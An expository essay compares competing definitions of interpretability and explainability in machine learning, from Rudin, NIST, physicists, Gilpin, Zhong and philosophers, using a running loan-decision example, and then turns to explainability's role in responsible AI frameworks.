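Each g is a curve that turns one input into points. A logistic regression makes every curve a straight line, while an additive model lets the points for income rise steeply at first and then level off. As on the scorecard, everyone with the same income gets the same points for it. The simple form therefore can't express combinations, such as missed payments mattering more when income is low.

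Rudin uses the *Rashomon set*, meaning all the models whose accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best, to explain why we might expect such results elsewhere. When data is limited, many quite different models may fall within that margin, and the more there are, the better the chance that one of them is simple. Rudin presents this as a probable explanation and doesn't claim that every dataset has an accurate simple model.

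These examples are persuasive but come largely from Rudin's own projects. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. Explainable boosting machines (a modern kind of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) did best on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number. No method was reliably best on the 79 where the task was to choose between two classes, and the characteristics of a dataset were little help in predicting which method would do best. Approving or refusing a loan is a choice between two classes, so a lender would have to try several methods.

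Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models with one another, so their results don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up its ensemble. They cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that it covered fewer kinds of model and a narrower set of data. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for the sparsest possible model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Rudin had already conceded that interpretable models take more computing and more expert time, but considers a flawed decision about someone's liberty worse.

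Images are harder, because people can't interpret a short list of pixels. Rudin's solution is to add a *prototype layer* to a neural network. During training, the network selects parts of training pictures that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new picture, it finds the parts most similar to its stored prototypes and uses the weighted sum of the similarities to choose the class. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. A birdwatcher can check whether the head in the new picture looks like the prototype. But the network still computes the similarity through layers that nobody can follow by hand, so only the model's last step is interpretable.

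Rudin has no comparable example for language. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) observe in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* that deep learning automated tasks once thought very difficult for computers. Nobody has built a scorecard that can summarise a contract. A model with billions of parameters can't be simulatable however it is designed, although researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what its parts do. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box but reports never having met one in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Most of that work involved structured data, so a hospital that wants to summarise doctors' notes is in a different position from a lender with three columns of figures.

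Lipton warns that transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term, but if they predict less accurately, patients are worse off later. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where someone has checked that an interpretable model performs as well as a black box, and it weakens as the accuracy gap grows.

### The use of a partial explanation

An incomplete explanation can still help someone who knows it is incomplete. Lipton gives the example of a diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases. The doctor learns something useful without learning how the model works. A post-hoc method also lets an organisation keep a more accurate model, where one exists.

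Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation can expose a serious fault in a black box. Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for reading chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. But adding a post-hoc explanation gives developers two models to troubleshoot, and an explanation that shows no fault doesn't prove that the black box is sound.

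The disagreement is therefore smaller than the title of Rudin's paper suggests. A developer looking for faults can discard a misleading explanation and look for another, but an applicant who gets one letter explaining a decision has nothing to compare it with, and a court relying on that letter may never discover that it was wrong.

### Do people use clear models better?

Everything so far assumes that people benefit from seeing how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and was shown either with its weights or as a black box. Because the models gave the same predictions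 for the typical apartments, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the clear two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), so it was more simulatable in practice as well as in theory. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input black box (p = 0.5). On typical apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it.

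The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People with the interpretable model stayed closer to this bad prediction than people with a black box did (p = 0.003), even though they could see the $350,000 figure. For the less unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly by this measure.

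The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Worse with a clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Worse with a clear model, but only without the warning |

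The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and ends at $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box either (p = 0.205).

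Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload caused the disadvantage. People focused on the model's weights may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage disappeared when they were plainly warned. The results for the clear model with eight inputs fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who used it did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

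The findings count against the idea that seeing a model's calculation is enough to make people good at supervising it. They don't show that post-hoc explanations work better, because the people with a black box got no explanation. The participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar job, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. The researchers could design a case the model would get wrong only because they had read the weights and seen that it overvalued bathrooms. Interpretability therefore helped the people who examined the model in advance, which is roughly what an auditor does.

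### A law requiring interpretable models

In November 2026 the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril took up Rudin's argument in *L'IA n'a pas besoin d'être une boîte noire* ("AI does not need to be a black box"), an article in the newsletter Gargant'IA. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes Kayser-Bril's proposal that lawmakers could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because people will buy a mysterious box but not a short list of conditions they can apply in their head.

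Rudin had already suggested nearly the same rule for certain high-stakes decisions. Her answer to the commercial problem was that a public body or charity could pay the developer a lump sum and release the model to everyone. She also acknowledges that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

"Performs as well" would be hard to define. A test on 1,000 applicants can't reliably distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 91% of the time, so the law would need to set a margin and specify who supplies the test data. It would also need to specify how hard an operator must look for an interpretable model. Billa and colleagues found that no interpretable classifier was dependably the best, so a lender that tries three methods and fails hasn't shown that a fourth would fail.

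Rudin's weaker proposal avoids some of this. Anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender would therefore have to try at least one interpretable method, and a supervisor could judge whether the ensemble's extra accuracy was worth having. This rule seems more workable because nobody has to prove that no good interpretable model exists.

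Either rule would have to specify which kind of interpretability it requires. Billa and colleagues count the nearest-neighbour method as interpretable because of its algorithmic transparency. A lender could use it to compare each applicant with 200,000 past customers and comply with a loosely worded law, even though no clerk could repeat the search by hand. A law that required simulatability would rule this out.

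## Other ways of drawing the line, and why they conflict

A legislator who wrote Rudin's rule into law would have to define "interpretable". *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2023) cites twelve works that attempt a definition, many of them nearly alike. Definitions in this field can also differ in the kind of thing they describe. The paper contrasts two from 2021, one describing a characteristic of a predictor and the other a set of techniques that help users understand AI systems.

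Rudin draws the line between models that a person can follow and black boxes with an explanation attached. Other authors distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" just as firmly, but they draw the line elsewhere because they want it for a different purpose.

### How a system works and what its output means

NIST's 2023 risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output, given what the system is for. In NIST's shorthand, explainability can answer "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what that means to the user.

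This nearly swaps the working senses of the two words. A clerk who adds up the scorecard learns how the system reached its decision, which NIST would count towards explainability. Interpretability in NIST's sense starts when the applicant learns that 40 points means "too likely to fall behind on repayments for this lender".

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST by Broniatowski (2021), bases this reasoning on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people who see a number or a text store a precise record of it and, in parallel, a simple "gist" of what it means. They prefer to base decisions on the gist, and experts do so more than novices. More detail about a mechanism therefore doesn't automatically give people the meaning they need to make a decision.

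Broniatowski gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car has to go to a mechanic. In another example, a doctor uses a logistic regression to help decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat. The explanation lists the model's weights and the patient's symptoms and shows that they add up to a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection. The interpretation, for the doctor, is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and may harm other people by promoting resistance.

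On this view, even a simple model may not be interpretable. Broniatowski describes an additive model of pneumonia in which patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. Anyone could read this off the model's curve, but seeing the cause took medical knowledge. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. The model was interpretable in Rudin's sense, but in Broniatowski's sense it was interpretable only to readers who knew enough to find the asthma result odd. SHAP does no better by this standard, because it gives people a stimulus "that they must then explain or interpret".

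Broniatowski supports this argument with a large psychological literature on gists, but cites only preliminary data for the claim that explanation and interpretation are separate processes. Even if people do store two representations, no experiment can settle which name each should have.

The line is also hard to apply to ordinary sentences. When an algorithm rejects a would-be tenant, Broniatowski counts "this applicant is a risk because there is no rental history" as an interpretation, but a few lines later presents "your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as a causal explanation that a person might give, though the applicant would learn much the same from either.

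NIST adopted the distinction but later changed its definition of explainability. Its October 2021 draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, defined explainability as the user's perception of how the model works, such as what output to expect for a given input. The danger was that users would get this wrong. In the draft, interpretability filled a "meaning deficit". By 2023, NIST defined explainability as a representation of how the model works, which a lender can write down and file, though NIST still wants descriptions to suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. An auditor working from the draft would have had to question users, whereas one working from the 2023 text could start with the lender's documents.

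NIST is again revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which affects these definitions. In the summer of 2026, the online edition still had the original wording, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

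### A model's structure and its scientific content

Physicists had formulas that they could follow but not account for long before they had neural networks. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, wanted terms that would cover both. They treat a machine-learned model as no different from a classical one except in size, and write either as

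f_θ(x)

where x is the input and θ stands for parameters that earlier data have fixed. A model is interpretable if a person can read off what f, or some part of it, does. It is explainable if the person can then connect θ with what the field already knows.

Newton's law of gravity shows the difference. It says that the force between two masses is

F = G·m1·m2 / r²

Interpretability depends on the form of the equation for Newton's law of gravity. A reader can see that doubling the distance r cuts the force to a quarter, whatever the value of the constant G. Explainability depends on how the equation relates to the rest of physics. Astronomers have formulas for how the density of dark matter changes across the halo around a galaxy. They know what each parameter does to the curve but can't say why the curve has that shape, so Gambhir and colleagues call such formulas interpretable but not explainable.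 A lender's scorecard would be similar if it gave 10 points to everyone who applied on a Tuesday. A clerk could add up the score but couldn't connect those points to anything known about borrowers.

Gambhir and colleagues say that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because a scientist has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to domain knowledge. A *surrogate*, a fast neural network that imitates a slow physics simulation, seems to be an exception. Nobody can follow the network, yet physicists know the theory it imitates and where it stops being valid. Gambhir and colleagues reply that physicists know this because they have probed the network under different conditions, which is already a little interpretation.

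The reply saves the claim but makes it almost impossible to refute, because if any knowledge of how a model behaves counts as partial interpretation, nobody could produce an explainable model without partly interpreting it. The four combinations are also rough. Gambhir and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable, but in a footnote they explain its predictions by noting that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to mutate together.

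These definitions nearly reverse NIST's. NIST uses "explainability" for a model's mechanism and "interpretability" for what its results mean in light of outside knowledge, while Gambhir and colleagues use the two words the other way around. The reversal isn't exact, because NIST is concerned with a user's decision and the physicists with a body of theory. But someone who learned the words from one document would get the main point of the other backwards.

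### Which property requires the other

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judge an explanation on two scales. It is *interpretable* if it is simple enough for its user and uses words that mean something to them. It is *complete* if it describes the system accurately, and the more situations it lets a person anticipate, the more complete it is. An explanation can rarely be highly interpretable and highly complete at once. Printing all of a neural network's operations and parameters would explain it completely, but for ResNet, a well-known image classifier, that would mean about 50 million parameters and some ten billion operations for a single picture.

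Gilpin and colleagues think explainability requires more than interpretability. A system's account must also be complete, and the system must be able to answer relevant questions and stand up to an audit. By this definition, explainable models are only a subset of interpretable ones.

Their reason is partly ethical. Gilpin and colleagues consider it wrong to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limits the users can't understand. They would rather have methods that let people trade simplicity for detail, and would judge each method across the whole range from simple to detailed. In the loan example, the lender might send the applicant one sentence, give the SHAP list to anyone who asked for more, show its auditor the stand-in tree, and give the supervisor the full printout.

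Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, which proposes a General Framework for Generating Explanations, sorts the literature into three positions. In the first, interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and transparent models can explain their outputs by default. In the second, which Zhong takes from Gilpin and colleagues, explainable models are interpretable by default, but interpretable models are not always explainable. In the third, authors use the two terms interchangeably. Zhong chose the literature for relevance and says it can't show how common each position is.

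The first position contains two separate claims, however. Write E for "explainable" and I for "interpretable". If interpretability is a prerequisite, every explainable model must be interpretable:

E → I

If transparent models explain themselves by default, every interpretable model is explainable:

I → E

Gilpin and colleagues accept the first claim and reject the second, as do Gambhir and colleagues. The second position therefore reverses only half of the first. An author who accepted both claims would have to say that every model has both properties or neither, and might as well use the words interchangeably when sorting models.

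Two authors can also share the formula E → I and still disagree about a case, because they can differ on what explainability requires beyond interpretability. Gilpin and colleagues require completeness, while Gambhir and colleagues require a link to domain knowledge. The Tuesday scorecard is simple, and its account of each decision is complete, but nobody can link it to anything lenders know, so it is explainable under the first definition but not the second.

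### Reading and giving an account

Zhong proposes looking at what people do instead of sorting models. The proposal uses two terms from research on knowledge management. *Sense-reading* means working out what some information means, and *sense-giving* means conveying a meaning to others. On this view, interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as an event, a model or another person's account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable.

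A refusal by the ensemble involves both interpretation and explanation. The lender's analyst interprets the SHAP list, then explains the refusal in a letter, which the applicant has to interpret. For Zhong, running SHAP is neither, because a program's output is candidate evidence until somebody makes sense of it. If the letter includes the figures and the applicant takes the 0.12 for missed payments as the gain from a clean record, the lender has given an explanation and the applicant has misread it.

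Zhong's definitions describe the passage from model to applicant better than the others do, and they show that it can fail at either end. But they are little use for a rule about which models a lender may buy, because they are relative to an observer and, as Zhong says, are not measurement scales. The definition of explainability is also easy to satisfy. An account only has to be *intended* to make the outcome understandable, so a lender might meet the definition with a letter that it meant to be clear but that the applicant can't understand.

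### Why "mechanistic interpretability" has that name

The term "mechanistic interpretability" conflicts most with Rudin's vocabulary. It refers to research on models no person can follow, which analyses the internal parts of trained neural networks to find how they compute their outputs. The network usually exists before the analysis starts, and nobody designed it to be readable.

Suppose the lender has a third version of its system, a language model that reads an applicant's whole file and answers "approve" or "refuse". Researchers run it on pairs of files that are identical except that one mentions missed payments, and look for internal components that are active for one file and inactive for the other. They switch off a group of these components and rerun the model on 100 previously refused files, all with missed payments. It now approves 70. If the same intervention leaves its decisions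 on other files almost unchanged, the researchers have good evidence that this group, called a *circuit*, helps to turn missed payments into refusals. They still don't know what produced the other 30 refusals. These figures are invented, but researchers often compare activity and then intervene in this way.

"Interpretability" here means a field of study. In 2018, Gilpin and colleagues similarly defined it, loosely, as the science of comprehending what a model did or might have done. Such a science can study models that are not interpretable. Rudin instead uses "interpretability" for a property that a designer builds into a model, and puts work on a finished black box under "explainability".

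Circuit tracing doesn't entirely fit Rudin's account of explanation either. The researchers in the example examined and altered the original model, so Rudin's objection to substitute models doesn't apply to their finding. But a diagram of one circuit leaves out most of the network. Some methods also trace circuits through a simplified replacement for part of the network, and the objection does apply to those.

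Gambhir and colleagues accept the name "mechanistic interpretability" and treat the field's work as a major part of what they mean by interpretability. They add that fully understanding a model's structure also requires access to the model, published code and parameters, a description of the training, and the ability to repeat that training. By their definition, a proprietary model that users cannot access is uninterpretable, however simple its mechanism. They also doubt the popular practice of inferring a language model's reasoning from the words it "attends" to, because it is unclear how faithfully these patterns reflect the underlying computation. NIST's vocabulary places mechanisms under explainability, so the field would have to be called mechanistic explainability.

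The double meaning could mislead a buyer. A vendor might truthfully say that it has invested heavily in the interpretability of its language model, but a lender who learned the word from Rudin would take this to mean that a clerk can follow the model.

### Three systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to the three versions of the lender's system. Most of the entries are inferences, because the sources of the definitions never discuss these cases. The exceptions come from Gambhir and colleagues, who rank ensembles of decision trees as somewhat interpretable and deep learning as barely interpretable. The researchers can open and inspect the language model.

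| Definition | Scorecard | Ensemble with SHAP list | Language model with partly traced circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Interpretable | Explained, not interpretable | Partly explained, not interpretable |
| NIST | Explainable; interpretable to those who know what 40 points means | Partly explainable; interpretable only if someone adds the meaning | Partly explainable; interpretable only if someone adds the meaning |
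| Gilpin and colleagues | Interpretable and explainable | Interpretable, not explainable | Interpretable where traced, not explainable |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretable; explainable if the points fit what lenders know | Somewhat interpretable; explainable where the figures fit what lenders know | Barely interpretable; explainable where a circuit fits what lenders know |
| Zhong | Interpretable to the clerk, who can explain it | Interpretable to the analyst, who can explain it by letter | Interpretable in part to the researchers, who can explain what they found |

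The second column contains a contradiction. By Rudin's definition, the lender has explained the ensemble but has not made it interpretable. By Gilpin and colleagues' definition, the SHAP list is interpretable because it is short and uses familiar words, but it is too incomplete to make the system explainable. They conflict partly because Rudin applies "interpretable" to the ensemble, while Gilpin and colleagues apply it to the account of the ensemble.

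The definitions also conflict in the third column. The researchers have found part of a mechanism, but nothing about what a refusal means for the applicant. NIST would call this some explainability, while Gambhir and colleagues would call it some interpretability.

Describing the case without either word can show whether such a dispute is more than verbal. NIST and the physicists would probably agree that the researchers know how some refusals come about and that the applicant still needs to hear what follows, which would leave them nothing to argue about. Rudin would agree with Gilpin and colleagues that the SHAP list is short and incomplete, but they might still disagree about what the lender should do. Rudin would tell it to replace the ensemble if an accurate interpretable model is available, while Gilpin and colleagues would ask for fuller explanations of the existing model.

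Rudin and Broniatowski disagree even about the scorecard, which looks like the easy case. Rudin expects people to benefit from being able to see the calculation. Broniatowski expects many of them to need something else, and cites apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people how the model worked sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This is a question of fact rather than terminology, so better experiments could change either view.

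### Whether any of the lines is correct

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. If so, nobody can check whether a technical feature, such as a short rule list, captures the concept. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get it. A lender, for instance, can test for discrimination without understanding its ensemble. On this view, describing the problem as a lack of interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

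One answer to Krishnan's first argument is to start with cases that nobody disputes. Räz, in *ML interpretability*, agrees that it isn't clear what interpretability amounts to, but examines why linear models and decision trees are highly interpretable and how more general models, including additive ones, keep some of that quality. We can say quite precisely what is lost as models become more general. One weight describes the effect of income in a linear model, an additive model needs a whole curve, and in an ensemble the effect may depend on every other input. "Interpretable" can therefore have a clear meaning in particular comparisons even if no general definition covers them all.

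Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, think a general definition is possible and blame the confusion on people who conflate explanation, understanding and interpretation. They argue that four established philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else in science. On these accounts, a complex explanation may be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. A person interprets an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. The interpretation can cover all or part of the original, apply to one decision or the whole model, and preserve the original's structure or only approximate it.

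This would add a row to the table in which all three systems are explainable. Gambhir and colleagues say people interpret a model first and explain it afterwards, but for Erasmus and colleagues the explanation comes first. The interpreter then works on that explanation, even if it is only an unreadable list of weights and operations. In their account, a SHAP list would be an interpretation of one decision, usually an approximate one.

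Prasetya (2022) replied in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* that they had left out an important account, the *unificationist* view, on which a good explanation shows how many facts follow from a few patterns of argument. On this view complexity does count against an explanation, so a very complex neural network may not be explainable. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answered in *Interpretability and Unification* that networks are explainable on this view too. The exchange is about which philosophical account of explanation applies to networks. Settling this would not help the clerk, who can't use an explanation ten billion steps long.

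None of these sources identifies a fact about models that would make one line the correct one. The lines are conventions, and it is reasonable to choose between them by the failure one wants to catch. Rudin's line catches a lender that has attached a plausible after-the-fact explanation to a model nobody can follow. NIST's catches a lender that sends applicants pages of accurate detail they can't use, and the physicists' catches the Tuesday scorecard. But a line is of little use in a rule if two people who have examined the same system can't agree on which side it falls, and that is a problem for definitions that depend on what a user finds meaningful.

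Krishnan's advice to name the goal instead of the property avoids much of this, and some philosophers of medicine have taken a similar approach. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes "revisionary strategies" that replace opacity with a concept supporters consider more important, such as reliability. Those who favor reliability argue that hospitals should hold a machine-learning model to the same standard of evidence as any other medical intervention, and accept some opacity if the model meets it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

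In lending, testing a model can only partly replace explaining its decisions. A trial could show that the ensemble predicts defaults well, and a count of refusals could show whether it treats groups differently. But a refused applicant couldn't learn from either that the lender had recorded two missed payments belonging to someone else. To find the error, the applicant needs to know which entries counted against them, and someone has to get that information from the model.

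## Whether explainability is the core of responsible AI or one part of it

Some researchers think explainability supports everything else a responsible organisation has to do. Others treat it as one requirement among several, which an organisation may sometimes have to trade off against the rest. Responsible AI also covers what happens after an explanation is given. For example, if an explanation shows a loan applicant that their file contains someone else's missed payments, the applicant still depends on the lender to correct the record and reconsider the loan.

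### How explainability became part of responsible AI

Much of the vocabulary comes from ethics guidelines. The European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and several governments appointed expert committees to draft policy on AI, while companies and professional associations published their own principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. A few had "responsible AI" in their titles, including a declaration from the Université de Montréal and frameworks from the consultancies PwC and Accenture.

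Transparency was the most common principle in the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 73. They counted a guideline as mentioning transparency if it called for explainability, interpretability, disclosure or communication, so the figure doesn't measure how many called for explanations of a model's decisions. Responsibility, which they grouped with accountability and liability, appeared in 60. The guidelines often referred to "responsible AI" but rarely defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it fell on developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. One guideline proposed that society should make sure AI meets the public's expectations instead of demanding that it be understandable.

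Researchers in explainable AI also linked explainability to responsible AI. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues gave their survey the subtitle "toward Responsible AI" and argued that people who understand a model can detect bias in its training data, see which small changes to an input might flip a prediction, and check that only meaningful variables affect the output. They also asked researchers to consider the risks of explaining models that use sensitive data.

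Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, looked for an agreed definition of responsible AI in papers published in 2020 and 2021. Only five of the 254 papers they analysed explicitly set out what makes AI responsible. Authors often used "responsible AI", "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" interchangeably. Göllner and colleagues then wrote their own definition, in which responsible AI is human-centred, earns trust through ethical decisions, explains automated decisions to users and protects their privacy through a secure implementation.

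Göllner and colleagues' search terms probably influenced their result. Papers had to mention privacy and at least one of ethics, trust or explanation, but they didn't have to mention responsibility, which may be why so few defined it. All four search words also reappear in the new definition. The way terms were merged favoured explainability too. All five papers listed fairness, accountability and transparency, but only two listed explainability. Göllner and colleagues treated transparency as a synonym for explainability and put fairness and accountability under ethics, which gave explainability a main place in the definition.

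### Explainability as the foundation

In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) make the boldest claim for explainability, concluding that it "would not be possible" for responsible AI to exist without it. They compared 18 frameworks from academics, governments and companies and identified six pillars of responsible AI: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Earlier authors had treated explainability as another pillar, but Baker and Xiang treated it as the foundation of all six. Their argument is most persuasive when applied to fixing faults, because an organisation can't correct a fault until it has found it, and explanations help people find faults inside a black box.

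Baker and Xiang's example for fairness is a home loan. If SHAP shows that an applicant's gender contributed most to a refusal, the developers know that the model has a bias to correct. They also describe a study of models that predicted which young offenders would reoffend. The researchers used LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour on similar cases. LIME showed that the models relied largely on things the young people couldn't change, such as sex and nationality, whenever those inputs were available. With those inputs included, the models were also more likely to predict wrongly that men and foreigners would reoffend.

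For robustness, explanation can supply a measurement. One method finds, for each case x, a similar case x′ that gets the opposite decision, and averages the distance d between them:

robustness score = average of d(x, x′)

A lender might find that its ensemble typically reverses a refusal when the applicant's income rises by 1%, while another model does so only when income rises by 10%. The second model is less likely to change its decision because of a rounding error. The lender can use these counterfactuals to test the models without treating them as explanations.

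Baker and Xiang treat security as part of robustness and safety. In one study they review, a system monitored a network of connected devices for intruders and explained its alarms using SHAP, LIME and simple rules, so that human experts could choose a response. In another, researchers calculated SHAP values for a malware detector and used them to build extra training examples. The detector then did better on unseen data than one given only the usual training against attacks.

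The argument is weakest for privacy, which Baker and Xiang admit explanation supports only "in an indirect manner". Techniques that protect personal data can make a model more opaque. One is federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train models separately and share the models but not the patients' records. Baker and Xiang cite studies in which explanation methods still worked after such protection, including one in which adding noise to the data barely changed the SHAP values. An organisation can therefore have both privacy and explanations, but the privacy comes from the technique that protects the data. Explanations may even weaken privacy a little, since attackers who tried to reconstruct training images or copy a model had slightly more success when the model came with heatmaps explaining its output.

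Transparency is the easiest pillar to connect with explanation. Radiologists rated counterfactual explanations of a chest X-ray model more understandable than heatmaps or no explanation. In another study, students said they understood an admissions model better with LIME. But these ratings measure plausibility, and a radiologist could give the highest rating to an explanation that misdescribes the model.

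On accountability, Baker and Xiang cite a proposal to use explanation methods as forensic tools. If a self-driving car changed lanes to avoid one vehicle and hit another, an explanation of the lane change could help a court decide who was at fault. The court would still need a manufacturer or driver to hold liable.

In several of these examples, a measurement reveals a problem and an explanation helps to find its cause. Error rates showed which young people the reoffending models treated worst, and LIME pointed to the inputs behind this treatment. Researchers also tested three traffic-sign models with simulated camera faults and found that one performed best under most of them. Heatmaps suggested that this was because the model used features spread over more of the image. Such cases are good evidence that explanation is useful for many parts of responsible AI, but they can't establish that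 responsible AI is impossible without it, because Baker and Xiang collected cases in which explanation helped and didn't look for organisations that had managed without it.

### Explainability as one requirement among several

NIST's risk management framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Explainability and interpretability together count as one, and accountability and transparency as another. The other five are validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

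NIST's diagram has at its base "valid and reliable", which NIST calls a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them, while "explainable and interpretable" has no special position.

NIST also expects organisations to make trade-offs, such as between interpretability and privacy or between interpretability and accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Baker and Xiang's view, because if every pillar depended on explainability, giving up some explainability to protect privacy would also weaken privacy. But NIST supports part of their case, noting that people find it difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and that they can debug, monitor and audit an explainable system more easily.

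Microsoft's internal rules are an example of what a company does under the name of responsible AI. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's rebuilt Responsible AI Standard, which has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for AI that it buys and deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, and others apply in particular situations, such as when a system can act on its own or hold emotionally sensitive conversations. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's responsible AI staff supported more than 450 reviews of uses the company classes as sensitive and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. The company also has incident-response playbooks for 13 topics, which set out how teams should investigate and contain a problem. These counts show that Microsoft uses the procedures, but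 not how often a review changed or stopped a product.

The previous version of the standard, released in June 2022, sets out steps in detail (Microsoft, 2022). A lender that adopted it would have to write an impact assessment early on, describing its ensemble's likely effects on people, and get its reviewers' approval before development began. It would update the assessment at least once a year. It would also name the people responsible for overseeing the system, check that they could override it, and record how long it would take to withdraw the system if something went wrong. After release, it would monitor the system and take complaints from customers and the public.

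Only one of the 17 goals in that version concerns intelligibility, and it covers systems that inform decisions by or about people. Developers must design such a system so that its users and the people it affects can interpret its relevant behaviour, and must test whether they can do so reasonably well. Microsoft recommends a toolkit of explanation methods but doesn't require one. A team could therefore meet the goal with a clear screen and good instructions, as long as tests showed that people understood the result.

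Microsoft's principles come closer to Baker and Xiang's view than its procedures do. A diagram in the online edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* shows two principles, transparency and accountability, supporting the company's other four. Microsoft summarises transparency as "AI systems should be understandable" and accountability as "People should be accountable for AI systems."

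### A lender that explains every refusal

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and the women would repay as often as the men. All the lender's figures are invented. The ensemble uses income, missed payments and job tenure, but not sex. It refuses 150 of the men (30%) and 250 of the women (50%). Each of the 400 refused applicants gets a letter that faithfully gives the main reasons.

Many of the women's letters mention a short time in the current job, because more of the women had left work to look after children. Every letter is true, but none shows that the lender refuses women far more often than men, and a woman who reads hers can't see the men's. Baker and Xiang's test for the home loan doesn't reveal the disparity either, because SHAP can't report a contribution from gender when gender isn't an input.

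The lender can find the problem by comparing how often each group gets a loan. Microsoft's 2022 standard has a goal for systems that allocate resources in areas such as finance, employment and housing. Developers must set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource, then measure the actual difference. If the lender had set the maximum at 5 percentage points, a gap of 20 would be too large. The lender would then have to rework the design to reduce the gap, and identify and document any factors that justified what remained.

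At this stage, explanations become useful. Every applicant's SHAP values start from the same average score, so the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps in their average contributions:

average score of men − average score of women = Σ (average φi of men − average φi of women)

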